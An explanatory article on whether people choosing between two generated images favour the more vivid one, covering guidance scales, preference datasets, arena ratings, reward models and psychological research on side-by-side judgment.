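# Salience bias in pairwise human preference data for generated images

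## How people's choices between generated images are collected and used

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers have no formula for a good picture, so they ask people to judge. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two images made from the same prompt and chooses the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Millions of these judgments now exist, and developers use them to rank and train generators.

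Salience bias in pairwise preference data is a suspected tendency to choose the more eye-catching image more often than a stated standard of quality warrants. The relevant features are colour saturation, brightness, contrast, sharpness and the amount of fine detail, together called "vividness" here. Vividness can be measured on a single image, but salience depends on the pair, because it is how strongly a feature draws attention given what is next to it. A red coat is salient beside a grey one but hardly at all beside another red one.

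### Where the images come from

Many current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps until a picture remains. At each step, a neural network takes the noisy picture and the prompt and predicts what the clean picture looks like. Autoregressive generators instead build the picture out of small pieces (tokens), one after another, as a language model builds a sentence.

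Without help, a diffusion model tends to produce poor pictures that match the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, and its strength is the guidance scale. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, set out how it works. At every step the network makes two predictions, C with the prompt and U without it, and the program carries on with

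U + w × (C − U)

where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the result is simply C. At w = 7 the program goes far past C, in the direction that separates a picture of this prompt from a picture of nothing in particular. Too little guidance and too much both do damage. In *Diffusion Mental Averages*, a paper on what image models take to be the typical member of a category, *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) gives distorted monstera leaves as the result of scales between 1 and 5 and oversaturated images as the result of a scale of 12.

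Sadat and colleagues explain why a setting meant to enforce the prompt also changes the colours by splitting the difference C − U into two parts. One part points in the same direction as C, so adding more of it amounts to multiplying the picture by a number above one, which pushes pixel values towards their extremes. The other part is at right angles to C and accounts for most of the gain in quality. When they switched to a modified form of guidance that shrinks the first part, using the generator Stable Diffusion XL at a guidance scale of 15, average saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and contrast fell from 0.24 to 0.17.

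Autoregressive generators also use guidance, which adds texture to their images. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three such generators always choose the most likely next token. Without guidance, the images were nearly a single colour. When the generators used only the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, the images were overloaded with detail.

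Raising the guidance scale increases both prompt fidelity (how accurately an image shows what the prompt asks for, including a requested style or mood) and vividness. A person who prefers the high-guidance image in a pair could be responding to either.

### One comparison, from prompt to record

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collects people's choices through a web app. Suppose a user types "a fishing harbour in fog at dawn". The app returns two images, a soft grey one with boats half lost in the mist and another with an orange sky and every rope in the rigging sharp. The user can click on either image or call it a tie. If the user picks the orange one, the app replaces the grey one with a new image and the user chooses again. This continues until the user changes the prompt, so a single winner can appear in several comparisons in a row. The images come from several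 generators at various guidance scales.

Pick-a-Pic stores each choice between two images as a row in a table. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)*, each row contains the prompt, an identifier for each image and for the preferred one, the names of the two generators, a user number and a time stamp. Two more columns record the choice. The preferred image gets 1 and the other gets 0, or both get 0.5 if there is a tie. No column records why the user chose an image or what they wanted it for. If a user asked for a foggy harbour and chose an orange one, the row wouldn't show whether they preferred its boats or wanted a phone background and no longer cared about fog.

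The first version of Pick-a-Pic has 583,747 such rows for training. Three other large collections recur in this literature:

- ImageRewardDB, from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, holds 136,892 compared pairs, which trained annotators produced by ranking four to nine images per prompt.
- HPD v2, the second Human Preference Dataset, has about 798,000 choices by paid annotators.
- HPD v3, from Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, extends HPD v2 to 1.17 million comparisons and adds newer generators and high-quality photographs.

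Public arenas collect the same kind of judgment continuously. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor to Arena (formerly LMArena) types a prompt, sees the output of two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns their names. By 3 June 2026, Arena had 5,367,560 votes on 66 image generators (Arena, 2026). Artificial Analysis controls the process more closely. According to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company writes the prompts, screens the evaluators and makes them spend a minimum time with each image before they can vote. A third site, Design Arena, ranks models by blind votes.

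Artificial Analysis runs each generator at its published default settings, including the guidance scale. If a developer sets a high default guidance scale, the comparisons use more saturated images than the generator would produce at a lower setting.

### From votes to a rating

A raw win rate is a poor way to rank generators, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arenas use the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives every generator one score, s, and assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the odds of a win:

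log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = s(A) − s(B)

which is the same as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose voters prefer generator A to generator B in 60 comparisons out of 100, and B to C in 60 out of 100. The odds of A beating B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the odds of B beating C are the same. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405, so A's score is 0.405 above B's, and B's is 0.405 above C's. A's score is therefore 0.81 above C's, which corresponds to odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The model predicts that A will beat C about 69 times in 100, even if nobody has compared the two. Real votes never fit the model exactly, so the ranking program looks for the scores that make all the recorded votes together most probable, and it adds a margin of error to each score.

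The Elo scale, which comes from chess, shows the same scores in larger units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a lead in points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A's lead over B is about 70 points. The zero point is arbitrary, so Artificial Analysis fixes one generator, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1000 and scores the others relative to it.

A lead that looks large on this scale can mean only a modest majority of votes. In August 2026, Microsoft announced a new image generator that scored 79 points higher than its predecessor (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*, 2026). By the formula, voters would prefer the new generator to the old one in about 61 of 100 comparisons. On 29 November 2026, the top two generators in Arena's art category, both from OpenAI, scored 1,422 and 1,418 (Arena, 2026), which corresponds to an expected vote split of 50.6% to 49.4%.

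The basic ranking formula needs only three pieces of information about each comparison: the first model, the second model and the winner. LMArena released its ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, with a minimal example, based on votes about text, that reads these three columns. The formula doesn't use the prompt or the images, so A's lead is 70 points whether it wins its 60 comparisons because it draws hands properly or because its skies are more orange. The formula can also include other features of the outputs, which Arena does for "style control", a correction for differences in style, according to its *FAQ*.

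### Reward models and preference training

Ratings apply to generators, but developers also want to score individual images, including ones nobody has voted on. To do this, they train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. The training data are rows like the one for the harbour. The objective again uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with images in place of generators, so the probability that people prefer the first image depends on its score minus the second image's score. If the network gives the orange harbour 1.0 and the grey one 2.0, it predicts that a user will choose the orange one only about 27% of the time. Because the user did choose the orange one, training adjusts the network to raise that image's score relative to the grey one's. Training repeats this process over hundreds of thousands of rows.

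Researchers usually build reward models by further training an existing network. Kirstain and colleagues made their reward model, PickScore, from CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions, and the extra training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on a similar network. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues used a larger vision-language model, which processes images and text together. HPSv3 also returns a spread around each score, because annotators disagree and some labels are wrong.

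The simplest use of a reward model is to choose among finished images. Kirstain and colleagues generated a hundred images per prompt, varying the noise and the wording, and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Human judges preferred it to an ordinary output for the same prompt in 71.4% of cases. Researchers also use reward models instead of human judges to compare methods. *Guidance Matters* (2026) criticises this practice because several popular reward models give higher scores to images generated at high guidance scales.

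Preference training goes further and changes the generator itself, so that it produces images people are more likely to choose. The idea came from language models, where developers first train a reward model on human comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to raise its score. That recipe needs the probability of each complete output, which diffusion models do not supply. Xu and colleagues found a way around this with a method they named ReFL:

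1. The generator starts from noise and works through its steps as usual.
2. At a random point in the last ten of forty steps, the program jumps ahead to a prediction of the finished image.
3. ImageReward scores that prediction.
4. The training algorithm works out which small changes to the generator would have raised the score, and makes them.

The researchers chose the late steps because ImageReward's scores could not reliably separate good runs from bad ones before about step 30. They also kept some of the generator's original training because the generator otherwise overfitted quickly. Autoregressive generators do supply probabilities, and *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) is a recent example of reinforcement learning on such generators.

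Votes can also influence a generator without a reward model. Arena shares some of its feedback with developers and lets them test unreleased models under code names. A company can test several variants this way and release the one that does best.

### The four premises

At no point in this chain does anyone have to decide what the user with the harbour was responding to. The worry about salience bias is that the answer is too often "the orange sky", and that the error then travels along the chain. As an argument it has four premises:

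1. In quick side-by-side views, people pick the more vivid image more often.
2. Some of those choices depart from prompt fidelity, from realism (how closely an image resembles a real photograph of its subject) or from considered preference (what the same person would choose with more time, in the setting where the image will be used).
3. Datasets, leaderboards and reward models record the departure as quality.
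4. Optimising against them enlarges it.

Either premise could be false on its own. Premise 1 is about frequencies, so researchers can check it by measuring the colour, contrast and detail of both images in many pairs and counting which wins. It could be true while premise 2 is false. If high guidance makes images both more vivid and more accurate, voters who care only about accuracy will still pick the vivid one most of the time. Some people may also prefer the orange harbour on reflection, and for good reasons, even if they typed a prompt about fog. Testing premise 2 therefore requires some measure of which image would have been the better choice, which a table of clicks does not contain.

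Premise 3 can fail even if the first two hold. Voters' preference for strong colour affects a leaderboard's ratings only if some generators make more colourful images than others, and a correction for style might remove the effect. What a reward model learns depends on which pairs are in its training data. A model trained on many pairs in which a picture of a foggy harbour won, for example, could learn that muted colour suits some prompts.

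Premise 4 is about how training changes a generator's images. A reward model with a slight preference for saturated images might do no harm if a developer uses it only to discard pictures with six-fingered hands, or stops training early, but it could do a great deal of harm if thousands of training steps all push towards more colour. To tell which has happened, one has to compare the generator's images before and after training, on the same prompts, and have people judge them instead of the reward model.

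## When a preference for the vivid image counts as a bias

Researchers can test whether people favour vivid images by using one of several measures of vividness computed from pixel values. They can call that preference a bias only if they also have a standard by which the less vivid image would sometimes have been the right choice.

### Measuring vividness

Mean saturation is the simplest measure of how strong an image's colours are. A digital image usually stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, for red, green and blue. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023), a comparison of picture collections for aesthetics research, uses the HSV colour space, where a pixel's saturation is the difference between its largest and smallest numbers, divided by the largest. A grey pixel gets 0 and a pure orange one gets 1. A dark picture can have a high average, because a nearly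 black red (30, 10, 10) gets 0.67, while a bright pink (255, 170, 170) gets only 0.33.

Hasler and Süsstrunk (2003), in *Measuring Colourfulness in Natural Images*, looked for a number closer to what people see. They asked people to rate images in seven categories of colourfulness and fitted a formula to the answers. It turns each pixel into two colour differences,

rg = R − G
yb = ½(R + G) − B

and combines their spread across the image (the standard deviation, σ) with their average (μ):

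M = √(σrg² + σyb²) + 0.3 × √(μrg² + μyb²)

The results correlated at over 90% with the ratings. Because the index gives the average less than a third of the weight it gives the spread, it rises mainly with the variety of colours. A solid orange image (255, 128, 0) scores about 69, while an image that is half that orange and half blue (0, 128, 255) scores about 230, although every pixel in both has a saturation of 1.

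In *HSM3*, a program for computing the colourfulness index, Redfern labels a score of 0 as not colourful, 15 as slightly colourful, 33 as moderately, 45 as averagely, 59 as quite, 82 as highly and 109 as extremely colourful. When Redfern reduced film trailers to strips of colour, *The Lego Batman Movie* scored 91.3 and *John Wick: Chapter 3* scored 42.8.

Other colourfulness formulas exist, and they don't always agree. In *A Study of Image Colourfulness*, 516 people compared pairs drawn from 100 images, and Hasler and Süsstrunk's index matched their answers more closely than two alternatives did. But *ColorNet* (2019) describes a test on 42 images in which a different index did best.

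Root-mean-square (RMS) contrast is the standard deviation of lightness across the image. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* measures lightness in the CIELAB colour space, from 0 for black to 100 for white. If half the pixels are at 45 and half at 55, as they might be in fog, the contrast is 5. If half are at 10 and half at 90, it is 40.

Researchers can measure detail by edge density, the proportion of an image's pixels that lie on an edge. The Canny detector, a standard program, finds these edges by looking for abrupt changes in intensity. Edge density tends to rise with sharpness and fine detail, but it also rises with visual noise, so carefully drawn rigging and clutter can have the same edge density.

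None of these numbers is a judgment of quality. *Exploring the AI Obedience* (2026), which studies why generators have more trouble producing a plain colour than a cyberpunk image, uses edge density to detect faults, because an image of one plain colour should have no edges. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) treats colourfulness as one of five separate scores, alongside text match and learned human preference, and invents users who weight the scores differently, so one user might care a great deal about colour and another not at all.

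### Why salience belongs to the pair

A researcher who wants to know whether people vote for more colourful images has to use the difference in colourfulness between the two images in each pair, because the same image can be the more colourful one in one pair and the duller one in another. For example, an image that scores 59 for colourfulness is 44 points above an image that scores 15 and 50 points below one that scores 109. The same goes for contrast and detail.

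The difference in points between two images is only a rough guide to how much attention that difference draws. On Redfern's list, the step from "moderately" to "averagely" colourful is 12 points, and the step from "highly" to "extremely" is 27. A 12-point gap may therefore be harder to notice between two lurid images than between two ordinary ones. A pair can also differ in more than one way, as when one image has stronger colour and the other has finer detail. Only experiments on viewers can establish which draws more attention.

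### Why a bias needs a standard

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the even odds of a fair one, and a biased referee departs from impartiality.

Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) gives a rival account in which a bias is whatever tips a judgment one way when the evidence leaves it open. Human vision, for example, interprets ambiguous shading as a bump or a hollow by assuming, usually correctly, that light comes from above. On this account, habitually picking the more colourful image when nothing else decides the choice is already a bias, though perhaps a harmless one. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) argues against using the word "bias" in a neutral sense. The dispute matters little for salience bias, because the worry there is about error, which can only be judged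 against a standard.

Kelly's definition may still be too broad. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a referee who always misjudges one kind of foul, but does so equally often against both teams. The reviewer argues that this referee, though systematically wrong, is incompetent rather than biased. By the same reasoning, a voter who overlooks six-fingered hands equally in vivid and muted images is a poor judge of hands but doesn't show salience bias, which requires the errors to favour one side.

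Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs the more vivid image is also truer to the prompt. A voter who judged fidelity perfectly would choose the vivid image 60 times. A careless voter who got a random fifth of the pairs wrong would choose it about 56 times: 48 of the 60 and 8 of the other 40. A voter who chooses it 75 times is favouring vividness over fidelity. The 75 is evidence of bias only when compared with the 60, which depends on the standard the researcher picks.

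### Four standards

Prompt fidelity is the narrowest standard, because it covers only whether the image shows what the user wrote. *VisionReward* (2024), a reward model for images and video, breaks the judgment of an image into dozens of yes-or-no questions, with separate ones for richness, clarity, fine detail, realistic detail, errors in hands and match to the prompt. A researcher could use such answers to find pairs in which one image is richer and the other is truer to the prompt. But fidelity can't be used to judge details the prompt doesn't specify. If the user had typed only "a fishing harbour", the orange sky and the grey one would both be faithful.

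Realism makes sense as a standard when the prompt asks for something like a photograph. In *Too Vivid to Be Real?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure colour realism. They collected 189,490 photographs, used a model to caption them, and generated six images from each caption at guidance scales from 7.5 to 30. Each photograph therefore begins a series in which the colours become less natural. The researchers also had three trained annotators rate each of 6,690 images for colour realism. The annotators' ratings had an average rank correlation above 0.85, so people can apply this standard consistently when asked to.

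The photographs had a mean saturation of 0.33, but that number would be a poor test on its own, because a real fog bank is well below it and a real fruit stall is well above it. When Fang and colleagues withheld the caption from their automatic scorer, its accuracy in picking the more natural of two generated images fell from 83.6% to 77.1%. An unrealistic image can also be less saturated than a realistic one. *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* (2024) reports a mean saturation of 72.0 for camera images, in its own units, and means between 65.5 and 89.5 for different generators.

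Photographs themselves can mislead. *On Deepfakes and Dog Whistles*, an essay on the aesthetics of generative AI, describes a test in which someone used a Samsung phone to photograph a deliberately blurred picture of the moon, and the photo showed clear details that the picture lacked. In *Sycophantic synthetic eyes*, Seo blames similar processing for people's trouble capturing orange skies after wildfires, a case in which the vivid version would have been the accurate one.

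Considered preference depends on what the image is for. A phone background has to leave icons legible, and an illustration for a report on sea fog has to show fog. Under this standard, unlike fidelity and realism, the better image in a pair can differ from one person to another.

The remaining standard concerns all the images a generator produces, taken together. People might welcome each image on its own even though nobody wanted the whole collection.

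### Lee's distinction between outputs and worlds

The programmer Linus Lee argued for judging the whole body of images in an essay of 7 July 2024, *Epistemic calibration and searching the space of truth*. Lee had made a few hundred images with each of two generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the newer Midjourney v6. Midjourney's were beautiful, Lee thought, but they were packed with detail all the time and interpreted prompts literally. DALL-E 2's were more surprising and usually kept to one subject. Lee's explanation can be set out in steps:

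1. When people pick the better of two images, they tend to take the brighter, more colourful and more detailed one.
2. Preference datasets consist of such choices, one pair at a time.
3. Training on those choices changes what the generator produces in general.
4. A person who prefers the more detailed image in one comparison need not want every image to be as detailed as possible.
5. So training can produce a body of images that the voters themselves would not have chosen.

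Lee compares the preference for vivid images to a wall of televisions in an electronics shop, all on their brightest settings and showing oceans too turquoise to be real. Another comparison is the "loudness war" on the radio, where producers make each track louder so that it stands out from the ones around it. In Lee's terms, voters compare outputs when they should compare worlds in which the generator was trained on different datasets. Nobody can ask voters to make that comparison directly, because there are far too many possible datasets.

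Step 4 is the central and most secure part of the argument, as Lee's example of a well-calibrated generator shows. If 2% of the waterfall photographs in the training data include a rainbow, then 2% of the waterfalls the generator makes will include one. Now suppose that 60 voters in 100 prefer the waterfall with the rainbow. A generator trained purely to win that comparison should add a rainbow every time, since each one improves its chances. All 60 voters may have chosen sincerely, but none were asked whether they wanted a rainbow in every waterfall image. Public Discourse (2023), discussing Kelly's book, notes that an unbiased process can have a biased outcome, such as a randomly generated description that happens to flatter its subject. In Lee's case, the skew would come from the way training adds up the votes.

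The other steps need more support. Lee asserts step 1 as a general observation, without measurements. Step 3 may fail if the reward model learns which prompts call for muted colour or little detail. Lee's argument relies on DALL-E 2's lack of preference tuning, but Lee says that the comparison is not a rigorous study and that other differences between the generators might explain the result. The generators had different training data. DALL-E 2 also worked on pixels directly, while the others Lee considered run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, which might narrow the range of colours.

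Lee's evidence supports a bias towards detail better than one towards colour. Lee complains of "hyper-colorful" images, but calls DALL-E 2's colour inventive and Midjourney's flat and uniform. By contrast, in *Coarse is Better*, Borretti (2025) compared pictures from Midjourney v2 with new ones made by Google's Nano Banana Pro from the same prompts, and found the old ones bright and the new ones "muted and dull". But Borretti, like Lee, finds the newer images too precise, with nothing left to the imagination. These are two people's impressions of different generators, but they suggest testing colour and detail separately.

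### Hard cases

The standards can disagree about the same choice. In the table, "yes" means that choosing the more vivid image departs from the standard. Proving a bias would take a pattern of such choices, not just one.

| Case | Prompt fidelity | Realism | Considered preference | Whole body of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for neon colours | No | Only if it also asks for natural colour | Only if the user later prefers the calmer image | No, if neon stays with neon prompts |
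| The sharper image also has fewer errors | No | No | Probably not | Only if every image becomes equally sharp |
| A foggy scene comes out clear | Yes | No, if the clear scene looks real | Depends on the use | Yes, if fog disappears generally |
| Televisions in a shop | No prompt to compare | Yes, if the colours exceed those of the scene | Yes, if the buyer wants a calmer picture at home | Yes, if the buyer dislikes the setting across most programmes |
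| The user still likes the vivid image a month later | Yes, if it is less faithful | Yes, if it looks less real | No | Possibly |

Vividness can't always count as a defect, because some prompts ask for it. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), on learning what a user wants when goals compete, treats vivid colour as a goal in its own right. It uses a language model to rewrite prompts so that they call for neon elements and maximum saturation. A voter who picks the greyer of two images for such a prompt is choosing the one less faithful to it.

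When the sharper image in a pair also has fewer errors, a voter who checked for errors, such as extra fingers, and a voter who noticed only the sharpness would choose the same image. To tell these voters apart, a researcher needs pairs in which the sharper image has more errors.

An image can be realistic without being faithful to the prompt. If a user asks for a foggy harbour at dawn, a clear view with natural colours and correct shadows could pass for a photograph and still be wrong. A study that measured only realism would miss the error.

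Choosing from a television wall is similar to Lee's problem. A buyer who chooses a set for its picture is judging how every programme will look at home from a few minutes of turquoise sea. A screen with moderate settings also looks dull next to brighter sets on the wall, but may look perfectly good on its own in a living room. If the buyer takes the brightest set home and is happy with it, though, there is no reason to object to the choice by the standard of considered preference.

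### The objection that the choice is the preference

An economist might reject most of this, because the user saw both images and clicked on the orange one, and a free choice is the best evidence of what someone wants. On this view, calling the choice a bias puts a critic's taste above the user's. The objection has some force, since Lee and Borretti have different complaints about colour and a developer could not satisfy both by turning the saturation down. Kelly's book also discusses the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to notice bias in others and miss it in themselves, and a critic who dislikes bright pictures may have it too.

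The objection does not apply to fidelity or realism, however. The orange harbour does not show fog, even if a user loves the image. A developer who reads the click as evidence that the generator followed the prompt is mistaken about its accuracy.

The principle that choice reveals preference also has trouble when one person makes conflicting choices. Suppose the user picks the orange harbour in the app and, a month later, picks the grey one to hang on a wall. Both choices are free, so the principle gives no way to decide which should guide training. The economist can fairly reply that the user wanted different things in different situations and made no error in either. But then the click in the app is evidence about choices made in the app. A developer who uses it to predict what people want on their walls needs a further reason to think that the two kinds of choice agree.

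Lee's argument holds even if every click perfectly records what the user wanted at that moment, because the user chose one harbour image over another and expressed no view about a thousand other pictures.

The objection does hold for a user who asked for something pretty, chose the bright image, and still likes it where it hangs. By the standard of considered preference, that user has no bias to correct, even if a designer would dislike the picture, because the test compares the user's earlier choice with their own later one.

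## Why a quick side-by-side view may favour the vivid image

A user may pick the orange harbour in the app but the grey one for a wall because the app shows the images side by side and lets the user decide in a few seconds, while a picture on a wall hangs alone for months. Psychologists have studied both side-by-side viewing and speed, mostly with products, gambles and snacks. Their findings give some reason to expect premise 1 to hold, but applying each finding to generated images requires a further inference.

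### Judging things together or one at a time

People who see only one item have to rely on the features they can judge without a comparison. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) tested this idea by asking 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, undamaged dictionary offered more. This second difference was not statistically significant by itself, but the reversal between the two conditions was.

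Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a fault. When students see the dictionaries side by side, they can judge the number of entries by comparison.

If the reversal happens because people lack the knowledge to judge an attribute on its own, supplying that knowledge should remove it. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players, one with less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) and one that held more discs (20 against 5). Students who saw both players would pay more for the one with less distortion. Among students who saw only one, those shown the player that held more discs would pay more. Other students were also told that distortion in players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. In that group, students would pay more for the player with less distortion whether they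 saw one player or both.

For generated images, the prediction depends on which features people find hard to judge in a single picture. Someone who sees only the orange harbour can tell that it has no fog, but would find it harder to say whether its colours are a fifth stronger than they should be without a second image for comparison. Side-by-side viewing should therefore add weight to moderate differences in colour and sharpness, but also to small errors that are easy to miss in one image, such as a mast at a slightly wrong angle. Hsee's hypothesis doesn't settle whether vividness or accuracy gains more weight. In another of the 1996 experiments, Hsee asked students how clear an idea they had of the value of a given grade average or amount of programming experience. Researchers could ask the same about the colour and accuracy of single images.

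Judging items one at a time has its own distortions. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact dishes more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many other reversals between joint and separate judgments. A user's rating of a single image is therefore not necessarily more accurate than a vote between two.

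### Differences of degree

In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued that people who compare options overestimate how much some differences will matter to them afterwards. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems. Some students compared four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. The others considered only one figure.

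| Copies sold | Average happiness, comparing all four | Average happiness, seeing only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the sales figures expected to be much happier with 240 sales than with 80, while students who saw only one figure were about equally happy with either. But the students who compared did not exaggerate the difference between no sales and 80. Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparison inflates differences of degree, such as more or fewer sales, but not differences of kind, such as some sales or none.

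Hsee and Zhang then tested 243 students in China to see whether this leads to bad choices. Students could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate, and the proportion was the same among students choosing for others. Further students got only one option and weren't told about the other. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41 and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71. The chocolate's size made no measurable difference to how much these students enjoyed it.

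A user comparing the harbour images could make the same mistake. The user would correctly notice that the orange image has no fog, which is a difference of kind, but would overestimate how much pleasure its stronger colours, a difference of degree, will give once the grey image is out of sight. The colour would then outweigh the missing fog, and the choice would depart from the user's considered preference. However, none of Hsee and Zhang's experiments varied the colour of a picture.

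Hsee and Zhang's advice to shoppers suggests a way to collect better votes. They describe a man who compared two sets of loudspeakers in a shop and bought the ugly set because it sounded slightly better. At home, its appearance annoyed him so much that he moved it to the basement. They would have put the sets in separate rooms and given him a tea break in between. An image app could likewise show one image, take a rating, and show the other later.

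Hsee and Zhang still recommend direct comparison when people will compare the options again later, as guests at a party compare dresses, or when the goal is something other than enjoyment. Their example of the second case is an admissions officer looking for the students with the most academic potential. A developer who wants to know which image follows the prompt more closely is in much the same position, so the case against side-by-side voting is weaker when the votes are meant to measure fidelity to the prompt than when they are meant to measure considered preference.

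The evidence for distinction bias is also mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments online with 824 people (*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, 2021). They replicated the poem-book result, but not the result of an experiment with lists of 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words. They did not repeat the chocolate experiment, which is the closest of the three to choosing an image and then having to keep it.

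### A formula for what stands out

In *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) proposed a formula for the extra weight people give to whatever catches their attention. The first version covers choices between gambles, where a payoff is salient if it differs by a large percentage from what the other gamble would pay in the same circumstances. The formula ranks the possible outcomes by salience, multiplies each outcome's probability by δ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every place it ranks below the top, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A small δ means that people nearly ignore everything except the most salient outcome.

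In *Salience and Consumer Choice* (2013), the same economists adapted the idea to goods with several features. In their example, a shopper thinks a French wine is 50% better than an Australian one. In a shop, the French wine costs $20 and the Australian one $10, so the price difference stands out and the shopper buys the Australian wine. A restaurant charges $40 more for each, making the prices $60 and $50. There, the difference in quality stands out, and the same person orders the French wine.

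For a feature with value a in one option and an average value ā across the options, one measure of salience that Bordalo and colleagues use is

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

The feature with the larger σ gets a weight of 2/(1 + δ), and the other gets 2δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 1, both weights are 1, so there is no distortion.

Bordalo and colleagues describe this for quality and price, but it can also apply to two desirable features, such as colour and accuracy. Suppose the numbers below show how much a user values each feature of the two harbour images, in the same units. The values differ by a factor of three for colour but only slightly for accuracy.

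| Image | Colour | Accuracy | Undistorted total | Total with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange harbour | 3 | 15 | 18 | 14.0 |
| Grey harbour | 1 | 18 | 19 | 13.3 |

The average is 2 for colour and 16.5 for accuracy. For the orange image, the salience of colour is (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.20, and the salience of accuracy is 1.5/31.5, or about 0.05. For the grey image, the figures are 0.33 and 0.04. Colour is the more salient feature of both images, so at δ = 0.5 it gets a weight of 4/3 and accuracy gets 2/3. Without this distortion the user would prefer the grey harbour, but at any δ below 2/3 they pick the orange one.

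If the colour value of both images rises by 17, the gap between them is still 2 points, but the salience of colour falls to about 0.03, below that of accuracy. Accuracy then gets the larger weight, and the grey harbour wins 36 to 33.3. If the theory applies to images, a given difference in colour should sway voters more when both images are muted than when both are vivid. Researchers could look for that pattern in existing votes.

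The formula does not inherently favour vividness. If the less accurate image had no boats, accuracy could easily be the salient feature, and the user would give it too much weight. The values in the example are invented. To use the formula on real votes, a researcher would have to find out how much people value colour and accuracy in the first place, and a δ estimated from gambles might not apply to pictures.

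### Brightness and very fast choices

Researchers who use salience theory infer attention from the size of a difference. An experimenter can instead make one option stand out and count how often people pick it. *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues, 2011) describes such an experiment with seven hungry participants, who first ranked 15 snacks from best to worst. Each participant then made 1,050 choices between pairs of snacks on a crowded screen. In every trial, the researchers dimmed everything on the screen to 65% brightness except one of the two snacks. The snacks appeared for 70 to 500 milliseconds, and participants chose one by moving their eyes towards it. At the end, they ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial.

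When the snacks appeared for less than 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced choices more than the participants' own rankings did. At longer exposures the rankings mattered more, but brightness still had a measurable effect at 500 milliseconds. Participants who strongly preferred the dimmer snack picked it more than 70% of the time once they had 300 milliseconds to look, but when they preferred it only slightly, they still picked the brighter one at least 40% of the time.

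In a second experiment, five participants also had to keep a running count while they chose. The effect of brightness remained strong at every exposure time, including the longest, 1.5 seconds. Brightness might similarly affect someone who votes on images while doing something else, though the participants in this experiment were not judging the pictures themselves.

The snack experiments are a clear case of bias because a snack's brightness on a screen has nothing to do with its taste, and the earlier rankings provide a standard for judging the choices. But brightness and colour are part of what voters judge in generated images, so a voter who prefers the brighter picture may simply like bright pictures. A comparable experiment on images would need people to rank them at leisure and then choose quickly between pairs of them, with one image in each pair dimmed on screen.

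### Where people look before they choose

Attention could also affect slower choices, in which people look back and forth several times. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed a model of how this works and tested it with eye-tracking. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence about which option is better and decides when the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. The option the person is looking at counts in full, and the other is discounted. If A and B are the values of the two options, the average rate at which evidence for A builds up is proportional to

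A − θB while looking at A
θA − B while looking at B

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. At θ = 1, it makes no difference where the person looks.

Suppose the orange harbour is worth 4 to a user, the grey one is worth 5, and θ is 0.3. While the user looks at the orange image, evidence moves towards it at a rate of 4 − (0.3 × 5) = 2.5. While the user looks at the grey one, evidence moves towards that at 5 − (0.3 × 4) = 3.8. The orange image becomes the more likely choice only if the user spends more than about 60% of the viewing time on it. Vividness would have to hold the user's gaze for that share of the time to bias the choice by this route.

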